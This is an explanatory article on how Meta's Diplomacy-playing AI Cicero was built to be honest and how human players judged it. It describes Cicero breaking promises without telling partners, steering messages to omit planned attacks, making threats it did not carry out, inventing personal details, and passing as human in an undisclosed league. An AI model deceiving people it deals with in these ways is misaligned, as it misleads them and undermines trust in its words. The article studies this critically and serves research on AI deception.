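# How human players judged the honesty of Meta's Cicero in Diplomacy

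## What are Diplomacy and Cicero, and what does honesty mean in the game?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players that Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s and first sold in 1959. Each player runs one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and tries to take territory from the others. The game has no dice, and its outcome depends largely on which players agree, by talking, to help each other. Cicero is an AI system that plays Diplomacy against people and negotiates with them in ordinary English. Meta presented it in November 2022, and its developers described its dialogue as "largely honest".

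### The rules

The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Each centre supports one army or fleet, so players can build units when they gain centres and must disband units when they lose them. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright, but this is uncommon. Most games end by agreement or at a fixed date, and the players share the points. In the league where Meta tested Cicero, play ended after the game year 1908 and each player's score grew with the square of the number of centres they held, so eight centres earned four times as much as four.

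Every spring and fall turn begins with private messages between pairs of players, so nobody else can read what England sends to Germany. Then all seven players submit orders in secret, and the orders take effect at the same time. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water.

Players have to negotiate because they need each other's support. All units are equally strong, so a unit attacking another on its own fails, while an attacker with one supporter beats a lone defender. Most players start with three units and several neighbours, and can seldom break through without a neighbour's help. They have to ask for it, and the neighbour has to promise it before any orders are revealed.

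*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 *Science* paper on Cicero by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, states that all agreements are non-binding, and that players may be dishonest or "may simply change their plans". Because orders are simultaneous, a player who trusted a false promise finds out too late to react. Everyone expects some lying, but a player whom nobody believes will struggle to get support.

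### Cicero and the evidence about it

Cicero combines a language model, a planning module and a set of filters. The language model writes the messages. Its developers trained it on text from the internet and then on the dialogue of 40,408 human games from webDiplomacy.net. The planning module uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what the other six players will do, and chooses Cicero's moves in response. Each message starts from an intent, meaning the planned moves for Cicero and the recipient, and the developers trained the model to write text that fits those moves. The filters then discard drafts that are nonsensical, clash with the intent, or would damage Cicero's position.

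Three sources provide evidence of how honest Cicero was. Bakhtin and colleagues entered it in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people, without telling them that an AI was playing. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which the human players knew about the AI, and asked them to label the messages they sent and received as truths or lies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute Meta's claim of honesty. For *AI Deception*, they searched transcripts of Cicero's games and picked out cases of deception that the *Science* paper had not reported. Such a search can prove that deception occurred but can't measure how often.

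### One promise and five ways to read it

An invented exchange, loosely based on an example in the 2024 study, helps distinguish several things that people tend to call lying. England has a fleet in Norway. Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the strait to the south, from which it can reach either Norway or Sweden. England writes that Germany should take Sweden this turn, offers support from Norway, and suggests that they attack Russia together afterwards. Germany replies, "Agreed, my fleet goes to Sweden." When the orders appear, the German fleet has moved into Norway with the support of a Russian army in St Petersburg. With two units against one, Germany drives England out.

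Whether Germany lied depends on what it was planning when it wrote "agreed". If it had already arranged the attack with Russia, the message was a **lie**, because Germany knew it was false and sent it so that England would suspect nothing.

A **broken commitment** is simpler to establish. Germany promised a move to Sweden and did not include it in the orders it submitted. Researchers find this measure attractive because it does not require knowing what Germany was thinking, but for the same reason it cannot show whether Germany lied.

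Suppose instead that Germany meant what it said. Three minutes later Russia offered its support, Norway looked better than Sweden, and Germany switched. This is an **honest change of mind**, at least as far as the message goes, because the promise was true when Germany made it. But Germany never told England, which gave its orders relying on the old promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues discuss a milder version in which Germany agrees to go to Sweden and then, without telling England, goes to Denmark to defend against France. They count even this as deception, because it changes what England believes and may change what England does. That stretches the ordinary sense of the word, but they have a point, because Germany's silence after the promise is what misleads England.

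Germany could also have taken Norway without promising anything. If it had already secured Russia's support and answered "Interesting, let me think about the north", every word could have been true, and Germany would only have **withheld its plan**. Few players would call that dishonest, since telling an opponent where you will attack is bad play. Bakhtin and colleagues compare it to announcing rock in advance in rock-paper-scissors, and one of Cicero's filters exists partly to stop such leaks.

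Or perhaps Germany sent a **confused message**, such as "Agreed, my army in Munich will support you into Sweden." Munich is too far from Sweden for the army to give that support. The sentence is false and may mislead England, but Germany isn't trying to deceive. Humans write such messages when they are in a hurry, and language models are prone to them too. Cicero's developers acknowledge that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its own plans or showed a poor grasp of the game. They also found that it tended to invent details about its personal life, earlier games and trouble with the website, because human players chat about these things and the model had no facts to draw on.

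These categories overlap. A lie about a move usually ends as a broken commitment, and so does a change of mind.

### What each measurement can detect

Researchers have looked for dishonesty in Diplomacy in several ways, none of which covers all five cases. The table shows the three meant to establish what the sender did.

| Case | Sender's own label | Message compared with final orders | Message compared with the plan at that moment |
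|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Detected, if the sender admits it | Detected only if it names a move | Detected only if it concerns moves |
| Broken commitment | Detected only if already intended | Detected | Detected only if already intended |
| Honest change of mind | Missed | Counted as a broken commitment | No mismatch |
| Withheld plan | Sometimes detected | Missed | The omission is visible |
| Confused message | Missed | Sometimes counted as a broken commitment | Counted as a mismatch |

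The practice of labelling messages comes from *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, 2020), a study of 17,289 messages between human players. Senders recorded whether each message was meant to be truthful, and receivers recorded whether it seemed so. The instructions defined a lie as saying what one knows to be false in order to deceive the listener. The 2024 study also let players mark hedging about an alliance, or anything else they felt was deceptive, so some withheld plans will have been counted as lies.

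A sender's label records the sender's state of mind at the moment of sending, which is both a strength and a limit. In one of the 2024 games, a human playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labelled the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. The player may have changed their mind or labelled the message carelessly, but we can't tell which from the data. A bigger gap is that only the humans labelled their outgoing messages, so there is no count of self-declared lies for Cicero.

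The receiver's label is a measure of suspicion. It can land on any of the five cases, and on perfectly truthful messages too.

Comparing messages with final orders is the fairest way to compare humans with Cicero because it works the same way for both. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program that translates each message into moves and then checks whether those moves appear in the sender's orders. The program could not detect a false promise of friendship. In one game, a human playing Italy welcomed an alliance that Cicero, playing Turkey, had proposed. The researchers regard this as a deception, but Italy's message named no move to check. The program also wrongly flagged some messages as broken promises, as when Italy said it would make a move if Serbia was dislodged and the program ignored the condition.

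*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, sorted the 842 lies that senders had marked in the earlier human games. Only 286, about a third, contained words such as "support", "attack" or "convoy". In small groups of lies, senders feigned trust, made false excuses or claimed not to know something, and the largest group fitted no category. Sorting by keyword is crude, and some of the uncategorised lies may concern moves, but the result suggests that much human lying in Diplomacy is not about the next set of orders, so a method based on moves would miss it.

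The sources differ in coverage and often disagree about the same messages. In a sample of 1,611 messages from four of the 2024 games, the human senders marked 75 as lies, while an expert marked 16. They agreed on only three.

The best evidence for telling a lie from a change of mind would be the player's plan at the time of each message. Cicero's intents come close to this, because the software recomputes them whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. Human players leave no such record. In the 2024 study, they typed in their planned moves before the talking started, which is little evidence of what they were planning five minutes into a conversation.

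A reader of complete transcripts can sometimes work out the timing another way. If Germany wrote to Russia about seizing Norway before it promised England to go to Sweden, the promise was false from the start. Park and colleagues rely on this kind of reasoning, which works only when the player has described the plan to someone in a message.

### Which of these count as dishonest?

Part of the dispute between Cicero's developers and their critics arises because they mean different things by honesty. For Bakhtin and colleagues, the main safeguard was to base Cicero's messages on the move it intended to play at the time. By that standard, Germany's honest change of mind is not a failure. Park and colleagues hold that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and then upheld. Germany fails the second requirement even if it was sincere when it wrote to England.

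Park and colleagues also define deception without reference to intention, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. By this definition, a system can deceive whether or not it literally has beliefs or goals. They focus on patterns that help a system achieve what its developers trained it for, and explicitly set aside accidental falsehoods. The confused message about Munich would therefore not qualify, nor would a single betrayal like Germany's unless it belonged to a pattern.

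*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which proposes a scheme for classifying research on deceptive systems, reaches a similar verdict. It defines deception functionally, by what a system causes others to accept rather than by what its developers set out to build. It therefore classes Cicero as deceptive, while acknowledging that the developers were aiming for honesty and did not anticipate the result.

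Such definitions are attractive because they avoid an argument about whether software can intend anything. But they are further from what a Diplomacy player means by "you lied to me", which is usually an accusation about what the other side was planning all along.

### Precision, recall and F-score

Several studies of Cicero use the same three numbers to report how well a person or program detects lies. Suppose 10 of 100 messages are lies, and a detector flags 8 messages, 6 of which are lies. Its *precision* is the share of flagged messages that are lies, 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Its *recall* is the share of all lies that it flagged, 6 out of 10, or 0.60.

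The *F-score* combines the two as their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum:

F = (2 × 0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

An ordinary average of precision and recall would overrate a detector that does well on only one of them. A program that flagged all 100 messages would have a recall of 1 and a precision of only 0.10. The average of those is 0.55, but the F-score is 0.18.

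Counting correct answers would be even worse, because lies are rare. In Peskov's games, senders marked about 5% of messages as lies, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of the time and would find no lies.

The 2025 study's detector had high precision but low recall. In a test on 1,000 messages containing 80 human lies, it caught 19 of the lies and wrongly flagged one truthful message, for a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.24 and an F-score of 0.38. A flag is therefore strong evidence that a message is a lie, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that it is truthful, since the detector misses about three lies in four.

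Precision and recall are calculated the same way when players guess which of their opponents is Cicero. Precision is the share of their accusations that are correct, and recall is the share of the AI players they identified.

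## How was Cicero built to be honest, and how could its words and moves still part?

The developers had to keep Cicero's messages consistent with its plans while using a language model that learned to write from human Diplomacy players, who often lie to each other, and a planning module built to win. Their method keeps most individual messages consistent with the current plan, but does much less to make Cicero keep its promises through the end of the turn.

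### Training on messages from people who lie

The dialogue model learned by imitation, predicting each message in the human games from the board, the conversation so far and the planned moves of sender and recipient. But webDiplomacy stores only messages and orders, so the developers had to supply the planned moves for almost 13 million messages.

Bakhtin and colleagues could have paired each training message with the orders that the two players eventually submitted. They decided against this because some messages are lies and because players change their plans after writing. For example, a German player might promise England a move to Sweden and then attack Norway. If they had paired that promise with the attack, the model would have learned to write "my fleet goes to Sweden" when it planned to attack Norway.

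So they trained a separate model to infer the plan from the conversation, after removing the turns in which somebody had probably lied. They found those turns with a "lie score", which they define in the paper's supplement, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022):

L(sₜ, Dₜ) = maxᵢ,ⱼ Σₘ Pᵢ→ⱼ(m | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ)

Here Dₜ is the dialogue of turn t, and sₜ₊₁ is the state of the game at the start of the next turn, when everyone can see what the others did. The sum runs over a set of accusations m, such as "you lied to me last turn". For each pair of players i and j, a dialogue model trained without intents gives the probability that i would now send j one of these messages. The score is the highest total for any pair. The method needs no labelled examples of lies, because the model's training data already includes many complaints from players after a betrayal.

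The developers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The score measures how likely a complaint is, so an honest change of mind scores much like a lie, and lies that never show on the board will tend to score low. That was good enough for the developers, who only wanted to remove turns in which words and orders didn't match.

The resulting model then assigned a plan to every message in the dialogue data. For each message, the developers cut off the conversation at that point and added a line from each player reading "I've entered those orders", so that the model would treat the deal as settled.

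The lies stayed in the dialogue model's training data, but the plans attached to them changed. The German player's false promise is now paired with a plan to move to Sweden, so the model learns to write that sentence when the plan is to move to Sweden.

The developers tested the inferred plans on 194 messages they had labelled by hand. With the simplest version, 77% of the plans contained the orders mentioned in the message. Starting from a model that had already learned Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, and the inserted lines of agreement raised it to 93%. Removing the suspected lies added only the last 4 points, or about eight messages, bringing it to 97%. The test measures how well the plans match the messages, which is necessary for controlling what Cicero writes, but it does not measure honesty in play.

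### Choosing what to write about

Cicero's planning module chooses one set of orders for its units, and the dialogue model bases its messages to every other player on those orders. A deceptive system could have used one plan for its units and another for its messages. Bakhtin and colleagues based the messages on the real plan because this "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate", although they recognised that it risks telling opponents where Cicero will attack.

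The plan also contains proposed moves for the recipient. The software considers only moves that the recipient is likely to play, according to the planning module, and that a player in Cicero's position is likely to discuss, according to a model of human conversation. A move counts as likely if its probability is at least a tenth of that of the most probable move. From these, the software picks the one that gives Cicero the highest expected score.

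Suppose England has a fleet in Norway that could sensibly sail to the North Sea or stay put, and Cicero would gain more if the fleet left. Cicero will then suggest the North Sea. England may gain too, because the planning module predicts that players will favour moves that are good for them. But Cicero makes the final choice without considering which option is better for England. It is therefore a mistake to take Cicero's suggestions as friendly advice, even if every promise that comes with them is sincere.

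### Filtering the drafts

The dialogue model does not always follow the plan it receives, and Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, so the filters were important. Sixteen classifiers trained to recognise nonsense rejected about 53% of drafts in the live games. Two more filters matter for honesty.

The *intent-correspondence filter* uses a model that predicts orders from dialogue to estimate the probability of Cicero's intended move with and without a draft message. If the message lowers that probability by more than 0.005, the filter discards the draft. For example, if Cicero plans to attack Norway, a draft that promises a move to Sweden should make the attack look less likely, so the filter should reject it.

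The developers calibrated this filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero played against people. Annotators had found that 20 of the messages contradicted the plan behind them. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also discarded 24% of the other 993, so about one in twenty of the messages it rejected contradicted the plan. A Diplomacy expert reviewed rejected drafts from five more games, in which Cicero played against itself, and thought most were poor dialogue or "generic waffle" rather than clear inconsistencies. In live games the filter removed about 19% of drafts.

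In the calibration set, a filter that strict would still have left 7 contradictions among roughly 760 messages, lowering the rate from 2% to 0.9%. At 128 messages per game, about one message per game would contradict Cicero's plan at the time the message was written. This estimate is rough because it rests on 20 cases from an early version.

The *value filter* deals with the opposite problem, messages that reveal too much. For each of eight drafts, the software predicts how the recipient would play after reading it, then calculates Cicero's expected score if it makes its intended move. A score of 1 is a complete win, and the average player gets 0.143. If the scores for the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the filter drops the three lowest-scoring drafts and the software picks at random from the other five. The developers set these thresholds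 so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. When experts compared kept messages with dropped ones and had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time.

This filter favors messages that leave out hostile plans. If Cicero intends to take Norway, a draft that mentions the attack makes England more likely to defend, which lowers Cicero's score. A draft about something else leaves England exposed. A draft that reassured England would score better still, and only the correspondence filter would block it, because that filter rejects messages that make the attack look less likely. A message that changes the subject passes both filters.

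An illustration in the *Science* paper gives an example from before any filtering. Cicero, playing England, plans to land an army in Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea. Its message to Germany mentions both moves. Its message to Russia asks only, "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?" The question contains nothing false, but it omits the move against Russia, the part of the plan Russia would most want to know about.

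### Why a promise can fail before the turn ends

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the moves the sender and recipient would most likely make if no further dialogue occurred. In a real game, more dialogue nearly always follows, and each new message can change the plan. Cicero plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

In one example from the paper, Cicero is playing France and has offered England a truce, and its plan depends on England's reply. If England agrees, Cicero estimates an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet. If the reply is hostile, Cicero estimates about a 90% chance of an attack, and its fleet attacks Edinburgh instead. If England agrees but demands that Cicero abandon two of its positions, Cicero withdraws the fleet and keeps its armies where they are. This flexibility is useful, because a player who stuck to a refused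 offer would lose badly. But Cicero revises its plan in the same way when the new information comes from a third player, to whom it has promised nothing.

Cicero gives its earlier promises some weight when it chooses its final orders. The software adds a small term to each option's expected score, equal to 0.003 times the natural logarithm of the probability that a human in Cicero's place would play that move after the same conversations. Promised moves are more probable, so they get a slight advantage. The developers describe the result as a preference for consistency with the dialogue when several moves are about equally good.

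The Norway example, with Cicero playing Germany, shows how slight it is. The numbers are invented, but the rule is real. The turn lasts five minutes, as in the league where Meta tested Cicero.

| Minute | Event | Expected score, Sweden | Expected score, Norway | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cicero accepts England's offer of support into Sweden | 0.200 | 0.170 | Sweden |
| 3 | Russia offers support into Norway | 0.200 | 0.230 | Norway |
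| 3½ | Cicero accepts Russia's offer | 0.200 | 0.230 | Norway |
| 5 | Cicero's fleet attacks Norway with Russian support | 0.200 | 0.230 | Norway |

Cicero told England that its fleet would go to Sweden and later told Russia that it would take Norway. Each message matched its plan at the time, so both would pass the correspondence filter, but the final order still breaks the promise to England.

The small term does not prevent this. Suppose the promise leads the prediction model to give Sweden a probability of 90% and Norway only 2%. The adjusted score for Sweden is 0.200 + 0.003 × ln 0.90, or about 0.200. For Norway it is 0.230 + 0.003 × ln 0.02, or about 0.218, so Cicero chooses Norway. If Norway's score before the adjustment had been only 0.210, its adjusted score would have been about 0.198, and Cicero would have kept its promise. In this example the promise gives Sweden an advantage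 of about 0.011, a little over one percentage point of the game's total score.

The expected score also includes little penalty for losing England's trust, because the model that estimates it uses the board and recent orders but none of the dialogue. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the course of a game. A human player in Germany's position would probably consider whether England would believe them again.

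Cicero can change its plans without telling the player affected. A separate model, the message scheduler, decides whether Cicero should write to a given player. Its inputs include the dialogue and the state of the game but not Cicero's plan, so a change of plan does not by itself prompt a message. To save computing time, the developers also did not have the scheduler reconsider writing to one player, such as England, when a message arrives from another, such as Russia. They added two rules to make Cicero more talkative. It contacts everybody at the start of each turn in the first two years, and it writes to players with whom its initial plan for the turn involves cooperation. Neither rule covers a partner whom Cicero has just decided to attack.

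If England writes at minute four to ask whether the deal still holds, the dialogue model will draft a reply from the Norway plan. The correspondence filter should stop a plain "yes", and the value filter may stop a plain "no", leaving a vague reply. Andrew Goff, an expert Diplomacy player who worked with the team, gives a more favourable account in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. According to him, Cicero learned not to volunteer information, so a partner had to ask, but it would usually answer a specific question honestly. He also says it performed better even when it openly announced its attacks. Some of these announcements would have got through, because the value filter drops only three drafts in eight, and only when enough is at stake.

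**Messages can lag behind Cicero's plan.** In the league, Cicero had to conduct up to six conversations at once, and each message took 10 to 30 seconds to generate. To keep up, the developers assigned a separate machine to each conversation and another to updating the orders. A new message from England would interrupt the machine writing to England, but one from Russia would not. The developers concede in the supplement that messages would be "slightly stale" with respect to dialogue with other powers. In the example, the machine writing to England could send another assurance about Sweden a few seconds after the machine handling the orders had switched to Norway. A message could therefore differ from Cicero's plan even at the moment it was sent.

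**Cicero's planning module does not choose the moves it discusses for later turns.** The intent includes moves for the next turn, but a model that imitates human players fills them in, given the moves for the current turn. The developers did this to save time, and because the future position is too uncertain for careful planning to help much. The correspondence filter does not check these moves either, because it covers only what Cicero intends to do this turn. If Cicero offers to help England into St Petersburg next spring, the offer reflects what a human might have planned in that position. When spring comes, the planning module starts again from the new board, and the old offer affects its choice only through the small term for consistency. Human players also make vague offers about next year, but unlike Cicero, they can intend to keep them.

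### What the developers claimed

In the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had reached human-level performance by controlling Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), includes an example of inconsistent dialogue in which Cicero, as Austria, proposes that Italy move to Venice and later objects to the move. A reader of the conversation alone can't tell whether the plan changed between the two messages or the language model lost track of it.

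Team members gave more detail when they answered questions on Reddit in December 2022. One, writing as MetaAI_Official, said Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed, because it could change its mind, but that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Goff added that it only ever "lied" by accident, when it sent a message it meant and later changed its plan. The team also said that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score, subject to a penalty for straying from human-like play.

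Some press coverage dropped the qualifications. Vice reported that "Cicero does not lie" and that its designers had made it totally honest. By contrast, Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* reported that early versions had been outright deceptive, so researchers had to add filters to make Cicero lie less.

The design supports a narrower claim than "largely honest". When Cicero drafts a message about the current turn, it works from the move its planning module preferred at that moment or a few seconds earlier, and a filter catches about two thirds of the drafts that contradict that move. This rules out the crudest kind of lying, in which a system picks an attack and then writes a false promise to hide it. But Cicero can still change its move afterwards without telling anyone.

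The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* emphasises that Cicero's software has no equivalent of telling a partner that plans have changed. It compares two people who agree to share a flat and then change their minds. One gets a job in another town and says so at once, while the other says nothing for weeks. Only the first has treated the would-be flatmate decently. This is a fair criticism of calling every broken promise a change of mind.

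The essay is less convincing when it suggests that Cicero exploited a loophole in its instructions. That would require training in which misleading messages led to higher scores and so became more common. Instead, the developers used reinforcement learning to train the planning module's estimates in simulated games without dialogue, while the dialogue model learned only by imitating people. The value filter does select messages by their effect on the score, but it does not learn from the result. The loophole was in the developers' rule, which requires a message to match the plan only when Cicero drafts it.

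Jonathan May, a co-author of the 2024 study of 24 games, was harsher about the messages. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he called them "garbage" and said that what Cicero writes is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". But Meta's experts judged more than nine in ten unfiltered messages consistent with the plan behind them. The two judgements may conflict less than they seem to, because the experts compared each message with the plan that produced it, while a player can compare it only with the orders Cicero finally submits.

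## What did players make of Cicero when they did not know it was an AI?

During the 2022 league, Cicero's opponents read its messages and saw its orders at the end of each turn, but they could not see the plans behind the messages. Nobody had told them that one of the seven players was a program, so their games show how Cicero came across to people who had no reason to treat it differently from anyone else. Bakhtin and colleagues report how the players scored and whether any of them mentioned an AI, but they report no survey of what the players thought of Cicero, which is a large gap in the evidence.

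### Results of the league

Cicero played 40 games on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. These were "blitz" games, with five minutes of talk per turn so that a game fitted into two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. It faced 82 different people, who filled the other 240 seats. Of these, 37 met Cicero only once, while 18 played at least five games each and filled 129 of the seats.

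Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points in a game, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. Meta accurately reported that Cicero more than doubled the human average, but part of that gap exists because every point Cicero gained lowered its opponents' average. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share of the points, which would be 14.3%.

Cicero also ranked in the top 10% of the 45 people who played more than one game, three of whom had a higher average score. The strongest regular player averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero won an eight-game tournament within the league, which ranked its 21 participants by the average of their best three games. That rule favours people who play often, and only six participants played five games or more.

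### Why the researchers did not tell the players

Users of webDiplomacy had some general notice, since the site tells them that it takes part in AI research and that certain game modes include AI players. But its bots were for gunboat games, which have no messages and where, according to zultar's forum post *AI bots on webDiplomacy*, they could easily substitute for people. A league player who was exchanging messages with another player would have had little reason to think of bots.

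Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players that Cicero was an AI. They wanted to see whether it could pass as a human, which they could not test on people who already knew. They also expected players to try to identify the AI and then favour or shun it. In their earlier experiments with message-free Diplomacy, several players said they had tried, often unsuccessfully, to identify the AI so that they could attack it.

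The second reason is serious because six players in a game can gang up on the seventh. It also limits what the results mean, since Cicero scored 25.8% against opponents who took it for a person and might do worse against opponents who know it is an AI.

After the experiments ended, the researchers told all participants that they had played with an AI, asked for their consent to publish their conversations, and offered ways to contact the research team directly. Players could therefore decide about publication, but not about taking part in this particular experiment. In a passage on manipulation, the same supplement lists laws requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings as one possible safeguard.

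The claim that Cicero was "largely honest" concerns what it wrote about the game, but its opponents falsely believed throughout the league that they were talking to a human. The researchers' design was responsible for that, not any choice by the planning module, but a player who felt misled on learning this might not care much about the difference.

### Why almost nobody noticed

Bakhtin and colleagues state that no in-game message indicated that a player believed they were playing with an AI. One player mentioned in a post-game chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the other players in the league did not identify Cicero as an AI.

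The developers suspect that Cicero escaped detection because players were short of time and because humans sometimes make similar mistakes. The message counts support the first explanation. Cicero sent and received a total of 292 messages in an average game, or about three per opponent in each of 16 negotiating turns. Over a whole game, each of its six opponents received about 22 messages from Cicero, many of them presumably short, while also negotiating with five other people and working out orders for up to a dozen units.

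Players also could not apply what they learned about an opponent in one game to the next, because the site hid usernames during play. Even the two people who each played against Cicero 11 times could not tell during a game that they had faced it before.

Several features of the software hid signs that might have revealed Cicero as an AI. The developers instructed its dialogue model to write like a player in the top fifth of the site's ratings. Before the model wrote its first message of a game, the software showed it two sample messages by Diplomacy experts. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the openings written this way 73% of the time. Cicero also waited at least 15 seconds before sending a message, a delay introduced for technical reasons that also kept it from answering faster than a person could type. The developers also blocked verbatim repeats within a turn and about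 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", that tended to appear when the model invented a personal life.

In a test on 362 messages, the filters for nonsense caught 83% of the bad ones, so some still got through. In *Facebook AI attains human-level in Diplomacy*, a thread on the Sufficient Velocity forum, a viewer called HalaNisu described a video of a strong human playing against six copies of Cicero. HalaNisu counted about four messages in the whole game that made little sense, such as references to events that had not happened. One of the bots excused itself for ignoring a request with "Sorry, I didn't see that in time", which looks like a habit picked up from the human training games. If this one viewer's informal count is roughly right, each copy sent on average less than one odd message per game, which would have given an opponent in the league very little evidence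 that it was an AI.

An obvious error would not necessarily make a player suspect a machine. In the contradictory exchange about Venice, Cicero played Austria and one of the paper's authors played Italy. The author protested that the move had been Cicero's idea, offered support into the Aegean in the next message, and then agreed to stay in Venice. The author knew that Austria was a program and still let the error pass, so a stranger with two minutes left on the clock might well have blamed it on a confused human.

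The absence of accusations is also weak evidence because someone who suspected that Germany was a bot would have little to gain by telling Germany, and would be more likely to tell France. Bakhtin and colleagues do not specify whether they also searched the messages that humans sent each other. They suggest that slower formats would be a harder test because players negotiate in more detail. HalaNisu said live games normally allow 15 minutes per turn, and thought the shorter limit in Cicero's games handicapped the humans "immensely".

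### Did passing as human mean that players trusted it?

The league does not prove that players trusted Cicero, because a Diplomacy player who takes an opponent for a human still gives that opponent only limited trust. Suppose Cicero, playing Germany, promised England a move to Sweden and then attacked Norway. England would probably conclude that Germany was a liar, without suspecting an AI, since human players lie too. So many players in the league could have thought Cicero dishonest even if none suspected it was an AI. Only a direct question could settle this, and Wongkamjan and colleagues asked one only of players who knew about the AI.

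Meta AI (2022) made a much stronger claim when it launched Cicero, writing that it was so effective at negotiating that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". The announcement includes no figures for this and no statements from players.

The closest thing to a test is in the supplement to the *Science* paper, where the researchers counted how often players in the league helped each other's units move. They called a support "coordinated" if the player who received it made the supported move. This normally requires an agreement, so it is a reasonable sign of cooperation. Cicero gave or received 2.6 coordinated supports per game, while the humans in the same games averaged 3.5. The researchers concluded that Cicero was less coordinated than pairs of human players.

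Cicero's count is about a quarter lower than the human one, which suggests that players did not commonly favour it as a partner. But the count does not measure preference. Cicero may have had willing partners and failed to agree on details with them, or it may have needed less help. The count is also an average, and some people may well have liked working with Cicero more than with anyone else.

Where players did warm to Cicero, its honesty may not have been the reason. A second poster in the Sufficient Velocity thread passed on an argument from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that a human can't have full conversations with six people in a five-minute turn, so a long conversation is a sign that the other player considers you important. Cicero could talk at length with everyone at once, so it would have given every opponent that impression, which a human could not do consistently.

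The developers' simulations fit this argument. When Cicero played against six programs trained to imitate human players, its score depended almost entirely on how many messages it sent, and the researchers could see no effect from their content. They explain that in human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to make friendly moves toward each other. The programs had learned that connection, and a talkative opponent could exploit it. Real people are harder to fool than these programs, and nobody has shown that the league's players were fooled this way. But the players had also learned from human games, where talkativeness is a fair sign of goodwill.

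The poster also said that human players often threaten revenge on anyone who betrays them, and that some carry it out. The poster argued that Cicero wrote similar threats but did not follow through on them, and that its opponents took them seriously because they assumed a person was behind them. Another poster agreed that the opponents' ignorance had helped, but pointed out that many humans also make such threats without meaning them.

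Press coverage made the evidence of persuasion look better than it was. Gizmodo's *Meta’s ‘Cicero’ AI Trounced Humans at Diplomacy Without Revealing Its True Identity* describes the 40 league games and then mentions a case from the study in which Cicero changed a human player's mind. In that exchange Cicero, playing France, insists on keeping Tunis and persuades Turkey to look for gains elsewhere. The exchange was real, but it came from a test game in which one of the study's authors played Turkey. Cicero's partner in the study's other example of successful dialogue, a plan for an alliance between Austria and Italy, was also an author in a test game. These conversations show that Cicero could argue sensibly about the board, but not how a player who believed it was human would have reacted.

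Cicero's wins also don't prove that opponents believed what it told them, since a player can win by choosing better moves. The study of 24 games attributes Cicero's victories more to strategy than to communication, USC Viterbi reported.

### What opponents said afterwards

First-hand accounts from the league are scarce. One comes from a Reddit user, Specialist-Regret241, who joined the question-and-answer session that Meta's team held in December 2022. This user claimed to be a "generally crap player" who had done better than Cicero twice and lost to it once. Most of the comment is about the other players, who seemed to vary widely in skill but to include nobody whom Diplomacy players would place at the very top. The user then remembered that some of the people involved in testing and designing the variant were "pretty good". The user did not mention whether Cicero had kept its promises,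 or how it felt to learn that an opponent had been a machine.

In the same discussion, a member of Meta's team posting as MetaAI_Official explained that Cicero had joined a league of newcomers and people who had done well in other tournaments, designed by members of the online Diplomacy community. Another team member, signing as AG, credited a colleague named Markus, apparently the co-author Markus Zijlstra, with recruiting people and keeping the field balanced. AG added that, judging by personal feedback, participants had found the event great fun.

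That praise is for the league, was passed on by someone with a stake in it, and may date partly from before the disclosure. People who enjoyed themselves are also more likely to write to the organisers. The transcripts have a similar bias, because the researchers sought players' consent before publishing conversations, so anyone annoyed enough to refuse would be missing. This doesn't show that opponents were angry. On the available evidence, we don't know how most of the 82 felt about Cicero's honesty, during the games or afterwards.

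### How experts rated the messages

The *Science* paper contains one direct human judgement of Cicero's messages, made by two expert Diplomacy players rather than by opponents. They judged messages written for 126 game situations, deciding whether each one fitted the state of the game, whether it fitted the sender's planned moves, and whether it was notably good compared with what an average human would write. The messages came from three versions of the dialogue model, all without the message filters. The simplest version received only the conversation, the second also received the board and recent orders, and the third, which Cicero used, received the planned moves as well.

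| What the model saw | Fits the game state | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, game state and planned moves (Cicero) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

The middle column is the closest thing in the paper to an honesty score, because a message that contradicts the sender's plan misleads the reader, intentionally or not. Cicero's 92.9% means that 117 of its 126 messages were consistent with its plan and nine were not.

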